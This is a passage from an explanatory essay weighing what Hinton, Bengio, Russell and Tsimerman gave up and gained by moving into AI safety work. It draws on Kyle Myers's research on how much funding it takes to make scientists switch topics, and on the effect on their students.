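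Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers took 453 of these invitations from 2006 to 2009, most of them offering $2 million to $3 million, and scored how closely each one matched the past work of scientists who might apply. He then estimated how much the match and the money each affected the decision to apply, accounting for the additional competitors that more money attracts.

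The match mattered far more than the money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers estimated in a working paper that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), again found large switching costs, but added that targeted grants may still be worth the expense because the scientists who pursue them seem to be more productive.

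Open Philanthropy's first grant to Russell's centre came to about $1.1 million a year. That is roughly what Myers found it takes to get one biomedical scientist to make a small change in direction, and it supported a whole group. But Russell had changed direction years before the grant, and Bengio had done so two years before he launched LawZero. Neither needed to be paid to move, because each had come to think that the new problem mattered more. Myers measured the effect of money, not persuasion, and his results suggest that hiring famous mathematicians without persuading them first could be expensive.

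The pivot penalty applies to the five to different degrees. Bengio and Russell still cite much of the same computer science, so their moves would probably count as fairly short. Tsimerman's move would be close to the maximum, although he has successfully carried methods between distant parts of mathematics. Fame also gives all five readers an ordinary newcomer wouldn't have, so their safety papers might be widely cited even if they were mediocre. Hinton's contribution since 2023 has mostly been speeches and interviews, which citation counts don't measure.

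### Students and rivals

When a senior scientist leaves a subject, future students lose a supervisor who could have given them help they can't get from a reading list. Tsimerman's own supervisor at Princeton, Peter Sarnak, gave him one very hard problem after another and expected him to fail at most of them, so that he would learn where the difficulties lay. In 2010 Sarnak invited Jonathan Pila, an Oxford mathematician with a new approach to the André–Oort conjecture, and made sure the two met. Tsimerman combined Pila's approach with his own work in his dissertation, and 11 years later he, Pila and a third mathematician posted a proof of the full conjecture.

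However, Tsimerman had stopped taking most new students before he announced his move. He may have spared some people a wasted doctorate, but if he is wrong about the future of mathematics, the students he turned away have lost a teacher like Sarnak because of his forecast. Some students may not need the old field. 量子位 reports that in the week of the Fields Medal ceremony, one of his former students, by then at Anthropic, used an AI model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

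Bengio's and Hinton's departures hardly affected research on making AI more capable. Hinton told Lazarus that he often talked to his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who was worried but didn't think OpenAI could solve the problem by stopping its research. If Hinton is right that somebody else would have done his work, somebody else could also continue it without him, so his departure did almost nothing to slow AI down. It also did little to delay AI's benefits, such as the medical uses he still hoped for.

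### What they gained

In return, the scientists gained influence that few researchers have. Hinton can brief senators, Bengio has the backing of two governments, and Tsimerman directs an institute and works on a problem he considers more important than any in mathematics. Bengio's new research has also made him more hopeful. The exchange looks favourable for him and Hinton, apart from the worry, which they could not have avoided by continuing their earlier work. It is too early to tell whether it will be favourable for Tsimerman.

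Less famous people such as Jacob Coxon risk more by making the same decision, because they have no tenure or prize to fall back on. When Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs in October 2026, he was asking many of them to take a career risk that he had never had to take.
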